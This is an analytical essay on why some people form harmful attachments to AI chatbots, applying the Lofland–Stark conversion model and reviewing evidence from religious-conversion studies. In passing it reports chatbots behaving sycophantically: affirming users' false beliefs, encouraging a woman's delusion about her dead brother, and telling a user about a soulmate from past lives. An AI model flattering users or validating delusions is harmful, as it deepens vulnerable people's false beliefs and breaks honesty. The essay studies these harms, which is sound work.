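# Life transitions and weak social ties as risk factors for harmful attachment to AI chatbots

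## Harmful attachment to chatbots and the conversion model applied to it

Harmful AI attachment is a bond with a chatbot that damages a person's health, relationships, work or grasp of reality. Chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are programs that converse in ordinary language, and hundreds of millions of people use them every week. Particularly since 2025, doctors, journalists and relatives have described users who gave up sleep, friends or jobs for a chatbot, or who came to believe extraordinary things while talking to one. It is far from clear why these users came to harm when so many others did not.

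In *Becoming a World-Saver*, the sociologists Lofland and Stark (1965) studied how a small religious group won its first followers in the United States, and listed seven conditions under which a person converted. Three of them have obvious counterparts among chatbot users: a turning point in life, few close relationships with people who might object, and daily contact with the source of the new belief. If those conditions also predict harm from chatbots, a company could look for them among its users and respond. Testing whether they do requires specifying which harm they should predict.

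### Three outcomes under one label

The press mostly calls the harm "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients when the stories began but never saw one. He complains in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that "any time AI is involved at all, it gets labeled AI psychosis". The terms "AI delusions" and "spirals" are just as imprecise. Michigan Public (2026), in a report on a support group, says people use them for unhealthy attachments, breaks with reality and mental health crises. These labels cover at least three different things, namely emotional dependence, AI-reinforced belief and clinical psychosis. The three may well have different causes, so a life circumstance that predicts one need not predict the others.

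Emotional dependence is a felt need for the chatbot that the person finds hard to control and that displaces other parts of life. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe it as intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings, and they discuss it separately from delusional thinking. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a study of companion apps (chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner), describes signs close to those of other compulsive technology use: loss of control, distress on stopping, relapse, and continued use despite harm. Its score is based on users' own answers and does not mark a clinical threshold. Hours of use also don't show whether someone is dependent. According to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness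 among community-dwelling older adults*, similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance, or a central role in how a person manages their emotions.

A user can depend on a chatbot without holding any false belief about what it is. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relationships with AI companions, was sad to be "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else".

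AI-reinforced belief is a false or unsupported belief that grows or hardens because a chatbot affirms and elaborates it. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes a man named Michael who asked a friend to review code he had produced with ChatGPT. The code did nothing. The thousands of pages of conversation around it mixed quantum physics with spirituality, and Michael thought he had discovered a critical flaw in humanity's understanding of physics. Researchers usually suspect sycophancy in such cases, meaning a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, trace sycophancy to the way developers train the models. People rate a model's answers and prefer those that match what they already believe, and the developers then adjust the model towards the preferred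 answers. In conversation, the user's ideas and the chatbot's replies shape each other turn by turn.

Such a belief may not be a delusion. A delusion is a fixed false belief that persists despite contrary evidence, whereas a person may hold an AI-reinforced belief for a month and drop it when a friend finds the error. How odd a belief sounds is a poor guide to whether it is a delusion. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, point out that about one adult in ten in recent polling thinks AI is already conscious, and it is hard to call someone delusional for a belief that common. They raise the possibility of judging a belief by its effect on the person's life instead.

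In clinical psychosis, a person loses contact with reality. The diagnostic manuals list its signs as delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech and behaviour, and a loss of emotional expression and motivation. When Au Yeung and colleagues compared these signs with the reported chatbot cases, they found that delusions were common, hallucinations were rare, and disordered speech was not prominent. Some cases are still clearly psychosis. *You’re Not Crazy*, a published case report, describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She was taking prescription stimulants and had been short of sleep, and the chatbot encouraged the belief. Her delusions cleared after hospital treatment with antipsychotic medication. The psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotics,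 restarted the stimulants and continued her immersive chatbot use. Because there were several possible causes, it is unclear from this case how much the chatbot contributed.

Psychosis can also involve a chatbot that the person isn't attached to. Torous gives the example of someone in the early stages of schizophrenia, already unusually suspicious, who begins to think that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The illness would probably continue without the chatbot, because the delusion only happened to be about it.

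*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) gives rough numbers on how distinct the outcomes are. It covers 185 accounts of harm that a support group, the Human Line Project, gathered through its website, about half from users and half from relatives, partners and friends. Raters with clinical experience found delusions clearly present in 102 accounts (55.1%), leaving 83 without a clear delusion. In 50 of the 102, they found that the chatbot had validated the belief. Compulsive use came up in 13.0% of all the accounts. These figures don't measure how common each outcome is among users, because the senders selected themselves, the raters agreed only moderately on what counted as a delusion, and some accounts may have left out compulsive use that did occur. Clinicians do seem to see the outcomes separately, though. In a survey by the American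 Psychological Association (APA), 36% of psychologists said that their patients were developing a level of dependency on a chatbot, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions.

Romantic attachment to a chatbot blurs the distinction between dependence and delusion. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that people already use "AI psychosis" to describe intense emotional dependence, which is closer to a behavioural addiction. Yet they also list, among the delusional themes in reported cases, a dependence in which the user believes that the chatbot shares the feeling. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how safely chatbots respond to users in distress, treats emotional dependence itself as a delusional theme. Its simulated user has the core belief of being in "a real, deeply meaningful relationship with this chatbot" and finds human company shallow by comparison. This conflates a need with an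 unsupported belief. A person who would rather talk to a chatbot than answer a friend's call has a need, perhaps a very damaging one, but holds an unsupported belief only if they also think the chatbot loves them back.

One harm can still lead to another. Torous sketches a patient who manages an established illness well until a chatbot romance takes up their nights. The patient then sleeps less and sees less of other people, and the symptoms worsen. Even when the three outcomes occur in the same person, they are separate things to predict.

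People compared these cases with joining a cult because the users sounded like converts. Michael's friend felt that he was "talking to a cult member". Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* relayed accounts of users who thought they had a sacred mission, and Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* described people building a sort of religion around symbols that chatbots had generated. Pollak and colleagues add that cults and controlling relationships, like these users' relationships with chatbots, combine intimacy, unequal power and few outside checks on what is real.

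### The group and the data

The conversion model, which Lofland and Stark proposed in 1965, lists seven conditions intended to distinguish people who convert from those who do not. Comparing harmful chatbot attachment to cults provides no such way to identify which users are at risk. Lofland and Stark defined conversion as giving up one ordered view of the world for another, so someone who joins a group and attends meetings for months without changing their worldview has not converted.

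Lofland and Stark disguised the names of the group and its members, but the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Conversion* identifies it as the early Unification Church, a movement that began in Korea. The group was millenarian, and its members expected the world to be completely transformed and returned to the conditions of the Garden of Eden by 1967. A missionary whom Lofland and Stark call Miss Lee brought the message to a university town in the Pacific Northwest in 1959 and won five fully committed converts there in two years. Two women among the converts left their husbands and children. Local clergy and public opinion turned against the group, and in December 1960 it moved to a large city on the West Coast. Members typically lived together, worked menial jobs, put their wages into a common fund and spent their spare time looking for recruits.

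The researchers observed the group from inside between early 1962 and mid-1963. They also interviewed converts, their families and workmates, and some people who had taken an interest without converting. By mid-1963 they counted 21 converts and had complete information on the seven conditions for 15 of them. All their data fitted the model.

The model's perfect fit to 15 people is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because Lofland and Stark built the model from those same people. The converts from the Northwest had also joined before the observation began, so what is known of their state of mind before joining depends on what they and others later recalled. Lofland and Stark note that converts often describe how terrible life was before and how wonderful it is now. They offered the model only as a starting point for studying other groups. It became the most cited model in research on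 conversion, but later tests found serious problems with parts of it.

### The seven conditions

Three of the conditions, which Lofland and Stark call predisposing, describe the person before any contact with the group. The other four concern the encounter.

The first item on the list is tension, an acute and lasting sense of a gap between the life a person imagines and the life they have. Elmer, for example, a 26-year-old plywood factory worker, thought of himself as an intellectual and a young Edison. He had lasted one semester at the university and one at a state college, and he was assembling materials for a tiny helicopter for herding cattle. From the outside, the converts' troubles were not extraordinary, and Lofland and Stark think many people live under worse strain and never convert.

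People can deal with strain in many ways, so the person must also have a religious way of solving problems. Someone who blames their own psyche will tend to seek psychiatric help, and someone who blames society may turn to radical politics. One former soldier could not decide between the religious and the psychiatric account of his problems. He alternated between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of the veterans' hospital, and never converted.

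The next step is seeking, in which a person who has found conventional religion inadequate actively looks for something better. One such man went to Religious Science in the morning and a fundamentalist church in the evening. Seekers believed that spirits intervene in the material world and that everything in it, including their own lives, exists for a purpose. These shared beliefs were much vaguer than the group's doctrines, which seekers did not have to hold in advance.

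Timing begins to matter at the turning point, when a person sees old courses of action as finished or failed and must do something different. One graduate student, for instance, had just failed the qualifying examinations for a doctorate. A turning point differs slightly from a life transition, which is a datable change such as a move, job loss, bereavement, separation or leaving school. In this group, turning points mostly came from transitions, above all recent moves, lost work and the end of schooling. But the model depends on how the person sees the change, so a researcher who knows the date of a move still needs the person's own account of whether it ended an old way of life.

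The fifth condition is an affective bond, an emotional tie to a believer or, for chatbots, to the chatbot. The bond came before the belief, and Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." Lester, a graduate student who had dropped out of a seminary, became strongly attached to Miss Lee and turned his life over to her. Some weeks later, he told an observer that he still had not entirely reconciled the doctrine with his intellect.

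Outside ties are close relationships with people who do not share the new belief and could question it. People converted only if these ties were absent or neutralised. A German immigrant in his early thirties was strongly attached to his mother, but he did not write to her about the group until months after he had firmly accepted its teaching. She disowned him, but it was too late to prevent his conversion.

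The last factor is intensive interaction, meaning daily or even hourly contact in which believers use the new belief to interpret ordinary events. The same immigrant's older sister believed a little and lived in her own apartment. Members spent about 11 months persuading her to move into the communal house. Within two months of moving in, she was totally dedicated, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

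### The funnel, and two kinds of convert

Lofland and Stark picture the seven conditions as a funnel. The group's mission was to convert America, so in theory every American goes in at the top, and each condition then lets through only some of the people who met the previous ones. They hold that all seven conditions are necessary and together appear to be sufficient. They put no numbers on the funnel, but if, hypothetically, half of the people who reached each condition met it, one person in 128 would convert. Half of all Americans would meet the first condition, and fewer than 2% of that half would convert. A condition can therefore be strictly necessary and still be a weak predictor, on its own, of who will convert.

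The funnel orders conditions by when they take effect, which may differ from the order in which they arose in a person's life. For example, someone may have had no close friends for ten years. In the model, this matters only once the person has formed a bond with a believer and is considering the belief, because before then a friend would have had nothing to object to.

A person who meets the other six conditions but lacks intensive interaction becomes what Lofland and Stark call a verbal convert. Verbal converts profess the belief, and the core members accept them as sincere, but they take no active part. Four people in the study were verbal converts. Total converts also show their commitment in deeds, by giving time, energy and money and putting their lives at the group's disposal. In Lofland and Stark's account, the two types differ because total converts have daily contact with people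 who are already totally committed, not because their initial belief was stronger.

### How a turning point, outside ties and daily contact work

A turning point makes people more aware of their problems and more eager to act on them, and it loosens the obligations that kept them where they were. Minnie Mae, a young mother in the Northwest, had long been unhappy in her marriage. Shortly before she met Miss Lee, a missionary, she no longer had a pre-school child at home to look after. Lofland and Stark count this new freedom as her turning point. It left her with more time and fewer duties, but gave her no reason to believe that the world was about to end. Lofland and Stark think chance played a part, because they doubt that the group had much more to offer such people than other unusual religions did, and think it was simply the one on the scene.

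Outside ties, by contrast, supply people who notice the change and object to it. These people must be close enough to see the change under way, and the bond must be strong enough for their objection to hurt. Acquaintance is not enough. Lester was well known in his city's religious circles, and many people there appreciated him, but none of them was a personal friend. Other converts did have friends, but those friends were religious seekers themselves and encouraged them to go on investigating. Counting a person's contacts would not have shown whether any of them were close or likely to object.

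The clearest case of an outside tie surviving is that of a newly married student in his last year at the state university, who had begun to speak up for the doctrine as he grew attached to Lester and Miss Lee. His wife tried to accept it and could not. At the group's gatherings she seemed nervous, embarrassed and ashamed. One night, just before a prayer meeting, he rushed in and announced in tears that he would have nothing more to do with the group, although he still thought its message was probably true. He lost the belief altogether only months later, after he had stopped seeing the people who held it. Nothing in the account suggests that his wife out-argued Miss Lee. He chose between two attachments, and his belief changed afterward. This is only one case, and nobody can say what he would have done if he had been single, but it shows the proposed mechanism better than any other case in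 the article.

An objection can also come too late, or be one that the doctrine already explains. A newly converted soldier in Oklahoma wrote to his family about the movement, and his mother replied that he was a fanatic. He was deeply hurt at first. Then he recalled what other members had given up and decided that he now knew a little of the rejection that "our beloved Master" had experienced, so he took his mother's objection as evidence for his new belief.

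Converts learned to read events this way through daily contact with members, who could use the doctrine to explain even the most minor incident as part of a war between good and evil spirits, with the convert at the centre. Someone who heard such explanations once a week might find them interesting, but a convert who heard them every day, about the weather, the news and their own moods, came to use the doctrine as the ordinary way of understanding events. When a member had doubts, others were there to call them an attack of Satan and help the person through them.

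Daily contact seems to have deepened the commitment of the first converts in the Northwest. For many months, Bertha, Minnie Mae, Alice, Merwin and Elmer did little more than profess the belief. Then Miss Lee and Elmer moved into Alice and Merwin's house, a few dozen yards from the homes of Minnie Mae and Bertha. All five now saw her every day, and they became more and more absorbed in the group's work until they gave it everything they had. Lofland and Stark conclude that the contact produced the commitment, and the sequence of events supports them. But Alice and Merwin had to be willing to house a missionary, so some of the commitment must have come before the daily contact. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much.

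## How the conversion model fared when tested

Lofland suggested in 1966 that the model applied everywhere, but for more than a decade hardly anyone checked. Most sociologists who used it sorted their existing notes under its seven conditions. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested whether the conditions held in a very different group. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten groups. Both pairs concluded that close bonds and intensive contact with members matter, and that the other conditions do not hold in general. But neither pair had its own sample of non-converts, and one of the few studies that had one found more support for the role of outside ties.

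### A Buddhist movement in America

Nichiren Shoshu of America came from Japan in 1960 with fewer than 500 followers, nearly all of them Japanese women married to American soldiers. By 1980 it claimed more than 200,000, over 90% of them Westerners. Its members hoped to build a new civilisation by converting one person after another, much as the Unification Church did. But they kept their ordinary jobs and did not live communally, and their practice was mainly chanting a phrase to a small sacred scroll and getting others to do the same.

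Snow spent a year and a half in the movement as a nominal convert. He attended meetings about three nights a week, took members' phone calls at all hours and went out recruiting with them, and not everyone he met knew he was a sociologist. The study also uses a random sample of 504 testimonies that members published in the movement's newspaper between 1966 and 1974. The writers had belonged for 20 months on average, and the movement used the paper partly to attract recruits, so the testimonies are mostly success stories from committed members. Only 330 contained enough information on the writer's earlier outlook, possible turning points and route into the movement.

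There was little support for the conditions that are supposed to precede any contact with a group. Only 22% of the 330 had been religious seekers or had looked to the supernatural to solve their problems. Another approach was more common, with 35% having tried to deal with their difficulties through drugs, alcohol, dieting, exercise or sex. Others had turned to psychotherapy or politics, including a 23-year-old woman who had thought of herself as a political revolutionary. Greil and Rudy object that these measures were unlikely to detect an existing leaning towards the movement's ideas. This is a reasonable objection, since someone writing for a newspaper may leave out an earlier search. Even so, a great many people would have to have left one out for everyone to have met the requirement.

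Tension was common among members, but personal problems were also common among ordinary Americans. In the full sample of 504, 69% mentioned a problem such as meaninglessness or lack of direction, and members described about three personal problems each. Snow and Phillips cite a 1957 survey in which 75% of the adults asked had had trouble raising their children, 41% had had marital problems, and 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. Lofland and Stark had anticipated this objection and argued that converts feel their problems more acutely and for longer, but they gave no evidence for it, and the testimonies cannot provide any.

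Turning points were common. Of the 330 members, 238 (72%) mentioned an event that might count as one:

| Event before joining | Share of members |
|---|---|
| Unemployment or loss of a job | 16% |
| Divorce or separation | 14% |
| Military service or the draft | 12% |
| Dropping out of school | 11% |
| Time in an institution | 10% |
| Attempted or contemplated suicide | 5% |
| Close encounter with death | 4% |
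| None mentioned | 28% |

Snow and Phillips also offer a higher figure. Another 21% of the members had described themselves as hippies, wanderers or the like, and adding these gives roughly 93% at a turning point. This total is correct only if none of the 70 wanderers was also among the 238 members who mentioned an event. Some of them had probably dropped out of school or lost a job, so the true share is at least 72% but probably well below 93%.

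Of the 330, 58% joined through friends and 24% through relatives, a total of 82%. Snow and Phillips treat this as evidence that conversion does not require isolation. It does count against the idea that converts are loners recruited by strangers on the street, but a friend who already belongs to the movement is not an outside tie in the model's sense. Nearly all of Lofland and Stark's own converts also came through existing friendships, once Miss Lee had converted the first. The 82% is therefore evidence about affective bonds rather than outside ties, and those bonds often existed before the person had heard of the movement.

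People who stayed close to non-members and converted anyway would count against the outside-ties condition. Snow saw a good deal of this, although the article gives no count. The Buddhist movement taught that people bring their circumstances on themselves, so members tended to stop blaming those around them. One woman who had not got along with her roommate decided that the faults were her own, and the two then got on. Leaders also regarded every relative and workmate as a future member and constantly reminded converts to look after these relationships. In the early Unification Church, a wife's embarrassment had been enough to make a student leave, but the Buddhists' families apparently had much less reason to be embarrassed.

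The evidence supported the model on both bonds and intensive interaction. Of the 15 most active members in Snow's local group, only two had been recruited by strangers. As far as Snow could tell, people recruited on the street converted only if they became attached to someone in the group. A junior leader, usually the recruiter, looked after each newcomer, answering questions, coaxing them to meetings and visiting them at home to help them chant. The movement warned these leaders that newcomers who lost this connection would probably leave. Snow and Phillips conclude that conversion to any group is highly improbable without such bonds and interaction.

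### Do converts rewrite their past?

Snow and Phillips also raise an objection to the model that applies beyond their own data. Conversion changes how a person interprets events, including those in their own past, so converts describe their earlier lives through the new interpretation. The troubles and turning points that seem to have caused the conversion may therefore be a product of how the convert now sees the past.

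In his testimony, one young man wrote that he now saw his former self as a total loser, though "At that time, however, I thought I was pretty cool." Others said they had discovered their problems only after they began chanting. Members seldom applied the phrase "turning point" to a divorce or a lost job. A nurse used it for a convention in San Diego that she attended after she had been a member for some time. A shop worker, also already a member, described being born again at the 1974 convention, when the movement's leader waved at her from five seats away and made a "V" sign.

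Snow and Machalek (1983) extend this idea in *The Convert as a Social Type*. They argue, partly from the same Buddhist movement, that a distinctive way of talking and reasoning marks someone as a convert more than the content of the belief or the institution does. If they are right, a new member may learn to tell a story about a wretched earlier life.

How much of the evidence this objection removes depends on what "rewriting" means. Converts might invent events, pick out real events they would otherwise have forgotten, or give real events a new meaning. Snow and Phillips have good evidence that converts give events new meanings, but none that they invent them. Their own finding about the phrase "turning point" counts against invention, because someone making up a crisis to improve a conversion story would presumably present it as the turning point, but the members mentioned their divorces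 and lost jobs without doing so.

Greil and Rudy accept the objection for feelings and mostly reject it for events. They would more readily believe a convert's claim to have met the group shortly after moving to San Francisco than a claim that this was a time of great tension. Relatives or records can often confirm a move, but nobody can check a past mood. If the model is used on other people, evidence about life transitions therefore holds up fairly well, since a transition is datable by definition. The objection still applies to evidence about a turning point in Lofland and Stark's sense, because a convert's later account is a poor record of how the change looked at the time.

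Selective memory remains a problem even for dated events. A convert who has to explain a conversion will search the preceding months for something important, while someone who never converted has no reason to do so and may forget a move or a short spell of unemployment. Converts can also leave events out. The 28% of members who mentioned no turning point were writing testimonies, not answering a questionnaire, and some may have had a turning point they didn't mention.

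The 72% figure has no comparison group, which is a bigger weakness than its reliance on memory. It counts events at any time before joining or at the same time, and the converts were young Americans in the years of the Vietnam draft, so such events may have been common among their peers too. The testimonies alone cannot show whether converts differed from those peers. If, hypothetically, 70% of other people their age would have reported such an event, turning points would barely help predict who converts. If only 36% would have, converts were twice as likely to report one.

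### Ten groups compared

By 1984 there were enough case studies to examine where the model worked. Greil and Rudy collected every study they knew of that reported on all seven conditions. The studies covered ten groups: the Unification Church, Nichiren Shoshu, Hare Krishna, the Divine Light Mission (a movement with Indian roots), the Mormons, a breakaway Mormon group called the Levites, a UFO cult, two Christian groups (Crusade House and the Christ Communal Organization), and an occult church that its researcher gave the pseudonym Church of the Sun.

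They found affective bonds to be an important part of conversion in eight of the ten groups, and absent or neutralised outside ties in six. Seeking also appeared in six. They counted intensive interaction in all ten, although their summary table lists no evidence on it for the Mormons.

The two groups without bonds are weak counterexamples. The Mormon study recorded people joining a church but did not show that anyone's outlook had changed, so it may not have been about conversion. Members of the UFO cult were already committed to metaphysical ideas before they met its two leaders, and they saw following the pair as the next step in a search they had already begun. The group also discouraged close ties among its members.

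The result for intensive interaction is less clear. Greil and Rudy count the UFO cult as a case of it, even though members had little personal contact with one another, because the group demanded very high commitment and had to be the focus of everything they did. That is different from daily conversation with believers. Without the Mormons and the UFO cult, eight clear cases remain. Even for those, the result is partly true by definition, because an active member of a religious group is, more or less, someone who spends a lot of time with the group. To show that contact produces conversion, a researcher would have to find people who had the contact and see how many converted.

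Many of the classifications were also judgement calls. Richardson and colleagues had studied the Christ Communal Organization, whose members lived together at the time. They reported that most members' previous ties were weakened or broken, at least for a time, but that members were less isolated than Lofland and Stark's converts and some parents supported them. Snow and Phillips cite this work as evidence against the outside-ties condition, while Greil and Rudy count the group as a case in which it held. Both readings are defensible, which shows how loosely the researchers had defined a neutralised tie.

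Greil and Rudy also acknowledge that the model predicts what individuals will do, while their comparison treats each group as a single case, as if everyone in it had joined for the same reasons. At Crusade House, only about half of the people studied had changed their behaviour much by joining. High tension showed up only in that half, which could mean that tension leads to drastic change, but fits equally well with the idea that people who feel they have changed drastically remember more tension.

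They concluded that sociologists should stop looking for a standard sequence of steps. In their view, people convert as they come to see reality the way their new friends do, and the process works much like any other kind of socialisation. They agreed with Snow and Phillips that interaction is the key to conversion.

### Stigmatised groups and respectable ones

In Greil and Rudy's comparison of ten groups, conversion went with absent or neutralised outside ties mainly where the public regarded members as deviant. This was true of all five stigmatised groups: the Unification Church, Hare Krishna, the Divine Light Mission, the Christ Communal Organization and the UFO cult. Among the five respectable groups, it was true only of the Church of the Sun.

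There are only ten cases, but the split is lopsided. If the six groups with absent or neutralised ties were drawn at random from the ten, they would include all five stigmatised groups only once in 42 draws. But the result is fragile. If the disputed Christ Communal Organization is moved to the other column, four stigmatised groups and one respectable group remain among those with absent or neutralised ties, and chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided in the same direction about one time in ten. Greil and Rudy also made both classifications themselves, from the same published reports.

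They give two reasons why stigma might matter. The stigmatised groups asked recruits to leave jobs, studies and families for a new way of life, and people who do that lose touch with friends from their old one. Friends and relatives are also more likely to attack a belief or lifestyle that the public thinks disreputable, so a convert can hold on to it more easily without them. The ten cases cannot separate these explanations, because the five stigmatised groups were the same five that demanded a drastic change of roles. Shared housing does not seem to be essential, because the condition held in the Divine Light Mission, where only about a quarter of members lived communally.

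A group could hold strange beliefs without being disreputable. Members of the Church of the Sun believed in a wide mixture of occult ideas, but they had middle-class jobs and families, and nobody seems to have pressed them to give up their friends. They fit this account poorly because they had few close ties anyway. Perhaps people with few friends are more likely to join a group for company, whatever anyone thinks of its teaching. Isolation would then be a reason to seek out a group, which is different from having nobody around to object to joining one.

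Friends and relatives can even help a person convert to a respectable group. Richardson and Stewart argued that ties outside the group make conversion easier when those friends and relatives approve of the new outlook, and this seems to have happened in Nichiren Shoshu. These results suggest that it matters whether a person's friends would want to question the belief, not only whether they could.

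The groups split on seeking exactly as they did on outside ties, with all five stigmatised groups and the Church of the Sun on the side where converts had been seekers. Greil and Rudy suggest that people stumble on respectable groups through friends and relatives, but are unlikely to find a closed and disreputable group unless they are already looking. Many of these seekers were far from desperate. Researchers described them as curious about religion or the occult, and the members of the UFO cult were quite comfortable as seekers.

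### Studies that included non-converts

The most direct test of whether stress leads to conversion did not support the idea. Max Heirich's *Change of heart* (1977) compared Catholics who had become Pentecostals with a matched sample who had not. Many people in both groups reported high levels of tension, and Greil and Rudy report that tension did not significantly distinguish the two. The studies that had made stress look like a cause had questioned only converts.

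Heirich's result also complicates the argument about rewritten pasts. If conversion generally makes people remember their earlier lives as worse, the Pentecostals should have reported more stress than the matched Catholics. Snow and Phillips noticed this and suggested that the effect depends on doctrine. A Buddhist movement that promises to solve personal problems gives members a reason to find such problems in their past, and Catholic Pentecostalism might do so less. This is plausible, but it narrows the objection, because researchers would then have to check for rewriting in each group and couldn't assume that it explains every report of an unhappy past.

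Other comparisons did find differences. Ullman (1979), in *Change of Mind or Heart?*, compared converts with non-converts and found that the converts reported more stressful and traumatic childhoods, more stressful adolescences, more conflict with their fathers and, particularly often, an absent father. Greil and Rudy's distinction is useful here, because an adult convert may well reinterpret a quarrelsome father, but other people can confirm whether he was absent. The finding about absent fathers is therefore harder to dismiss. However, it points to an old loss or a lasting insecurity rather than to anything that happened in the year before conversion, so it doesn't support the idea that a recent life transition sets conversion off.

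Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) compared religious converts with people whose religious life had changed without a conversion and people who had experienced no religious change. The two groups that had changed differed from the third in what they reported about the preceding period, but differed little from each other. These earlier experiences were therefore associated with religious change in general and did little to distinguish the people who converted. A predictor of this kind might help identify who is likely to change, but not whether the change will be drastic or mild.

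All these studies relied on people's recollections. The sociologist Eileen Barker instead started with people who were being recruited by the British branch of the Unification Church and followed them. By the mid-1970s, anxious parents were hearing that the church's methods were practically irresistible, and some paid "deprogrammers" large sums to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up their belief. The church maintained that members had chosen freely. Barker asked for funding from outside the church and a complete membership list, so that she could choose interviewees at random. Arranging this took about two years.

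Barker tracked more than a thousand people who had signed up for residential workshops in and around London during 1979. She first published the results in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) and summarises them in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011). The Spectator's review of the 1984 book describes a programme in which guests were never alone and received constant flattering attention. Yet 90% of the guests did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to the review, 4% of the guests were full-time members two years later.

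Of about a thousand guests, a hundred joined and forty became lasting members. These guests had already volunteered for a workshop, so the rate among everyone members approached on the street must have been lower. Barker's main result is a count of who stayed and who left, which leaves little room for a sympathetic interpretation, although the church had invited her in and its critics called her an apologist for it. The result also fits the size of the British membership, which she put at under 150 when many people believed it was in the tens of thousands.

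All the workshop guests had close and flattering contact with believers, and nearly all went home unconverted, so a short period of intensive interaction is not sufficient for conversion. This doesn't refute Lofland and Stark, who meant months of daily contact with people to whom the convert was already attached. But the guests who disliked the workshop left, so contact that lasts for months is partly a result of wanting to stay.

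To find out what distinguished the few who joined, Barker collected questionnaires from members, workshop guests and people with no connection to the church. BRIN, an online catalogue of statistics on religion in Britain, lists samples of 224 members and 217 people who had attended workshops. According to Greil and Rudy, she found several differences in outlook and emotion between the converts and both the guests who had not joined and the unconnected group. They add, based on her data, that the importance of such prior dispositions may vary with a group's structure and how it recruits.

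The best evidence on outside ties comes from the American psychiatrist Marc Galanter, who carried out a similar study of 104 potential converts at around the same time. Greil and Rudy report that guests who considered joining but did not had more "outside affiliations" than those who joined. The joiners also had a stronger need for affiliation. Everyone in this comparison had come to a workshop, so the difference can't be due to isolated people being more likely to meet a recruiter. That is a large advantage over the case studies, which had no record of the people who met the group and walked away.

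The finding still rests on very few people. Barker describes Galanter's results as remarkably similar to hers, and if about one guest in ten joined, there were only ten or so joiners among the 104. An affiliation is also not necessarily a close friend who would object. The two differences may be connected, since people who have little company and badly want more might join for that reason, whether or not anyone at home would have argued with them. The Unification Church was also one of the stigmatised groups, where Greil and Rudy would expect the outside-ties condition to hold. The result supports the condition there but does not test it in respectable groups.

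Galanter also measured people's well-being during a workshop and found that they scored lower than a matched population of non-members. This is some of the best evidence that unhappiness can come before conversion, because most of these people had not converted and so had no conversion to explain. But the study compares workshop guests with the general population, so unhappiness may lead people to attend a workshop without affecting which of them stay.

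### How each condition stands

The counts in the second column are Greil and Rudy's. They include the Unification Church, the group the model was based on, so they test each condition on only nine other groups.

| Condition | Ten case studies | Other evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tension | Present in 7, partly in 1, absent in 2 | Heirich's converts reported no more than a matched sample; Galanter's workshop guests had lower well-being than non-members | Common among converts, but also among other people; may help explain who comes to look |
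| Religious way of solving problems | Present in 6, partly in 2, absent in 2 | At most 22% of the members that Snow and Phillips sampled | Not required |
| Seeking | Present in 6, absent in 4 | At most 22% in the same sample | Not required in general; typical of stigmatised groups |
| Turning point | Present in 5, partly in 2, absent in 1, no evidence in 2 | 72% of the same sample mentioned a possible one, with no comparison group | Unproven; dated transitions are better evidence than a remembered sense of crisis |
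| Affective bond | Present in 8, absent in 2 | 82% of the same sample joined through friends or relatives | Well supported, though the case studies looked only at people who joined |
| Few or neutralised outside ties | Present in 6, absent in 4 | Galanter's non-joiners had more outside affiliations than joiners | Supported for stigmatised groups that demand a new way of life; not required elsewhere |
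| Intensive interaction | Present in 9, no evidence in 1 | 90% of the workshop guests that Barker followed did not join | Well supported over months, but partly a consequence of joining; a few days are not enough |

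## What the model predicts about chatbot users

Most chatbot users who come to harm never meet a believer, so for the model to apply, the chatbot has to take the place of the missionary, the other members and the doctrine. Some of the seven conditions apply to chatbot use better than others.

The model also fits some harms better than others. It is a theory of how people come to believe something, so it applies most directly to AI-reinforced belief. An affective bond with the chatbot can't predict emotional dependence, because that bond is most of what emotional dependence is. Only the model's other conditions could predict it, mainly the turning point and the lack of outside ties. The model doesn't cover clinical psychosis, which can begin without any attachment to a chatbot.

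### The conditions one at a time

Tension applies to chatbot users in the same way, since it concerns a person's life before any contact with the church or chatbot. But a chatbot may relieve it more precisely than a church could, because it can praise each user for whatever that user most wants to be good at, while the Unification Church offered every recruit the same mission. In an openly speculative essay, the psychiatrist Tom Pollak (2026) guesses that the people most affected are those whose jobs or families have long left no room for intellectual adventure. He thinks the pleasure of pursuing an idea is so unfamiliar to them that they mistake it for a revelation.

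For chatbot users, the model's religious way of solving problems needs a substitute, and the obvious one is a habit of taking problems to the chatbot. Someone who already asks it how to handle a divorce is treating it as an authority on how to live. Religion seems to matter little here. Morrin and colleagues noted something religious or spiritual in only 5 of their 185 accounts, although the people who sent them may not have thought to mention it.

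Seeking should matter much less for chatbot users than it did for converts in 1960, because people often open ChatGPT for ordinary tasks such as writing emails, while hardly anyone found an obscure Korean movement without looking for something like it. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes Micky Small, who was using ChatGPT for help with her writing projects. She was soon spending more than 10 hours a day with a chatbot that called itself Solara and told her about a soulmate from 87 previous lives.

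A turning point could free up time, as it did for the young mother in the Northwest, and give the person something urgent to talk about. Luck should matter less than it did for religious converts, because anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. If the model is right, the onset of harm should follow people's transitions more closely than religious conversions did.

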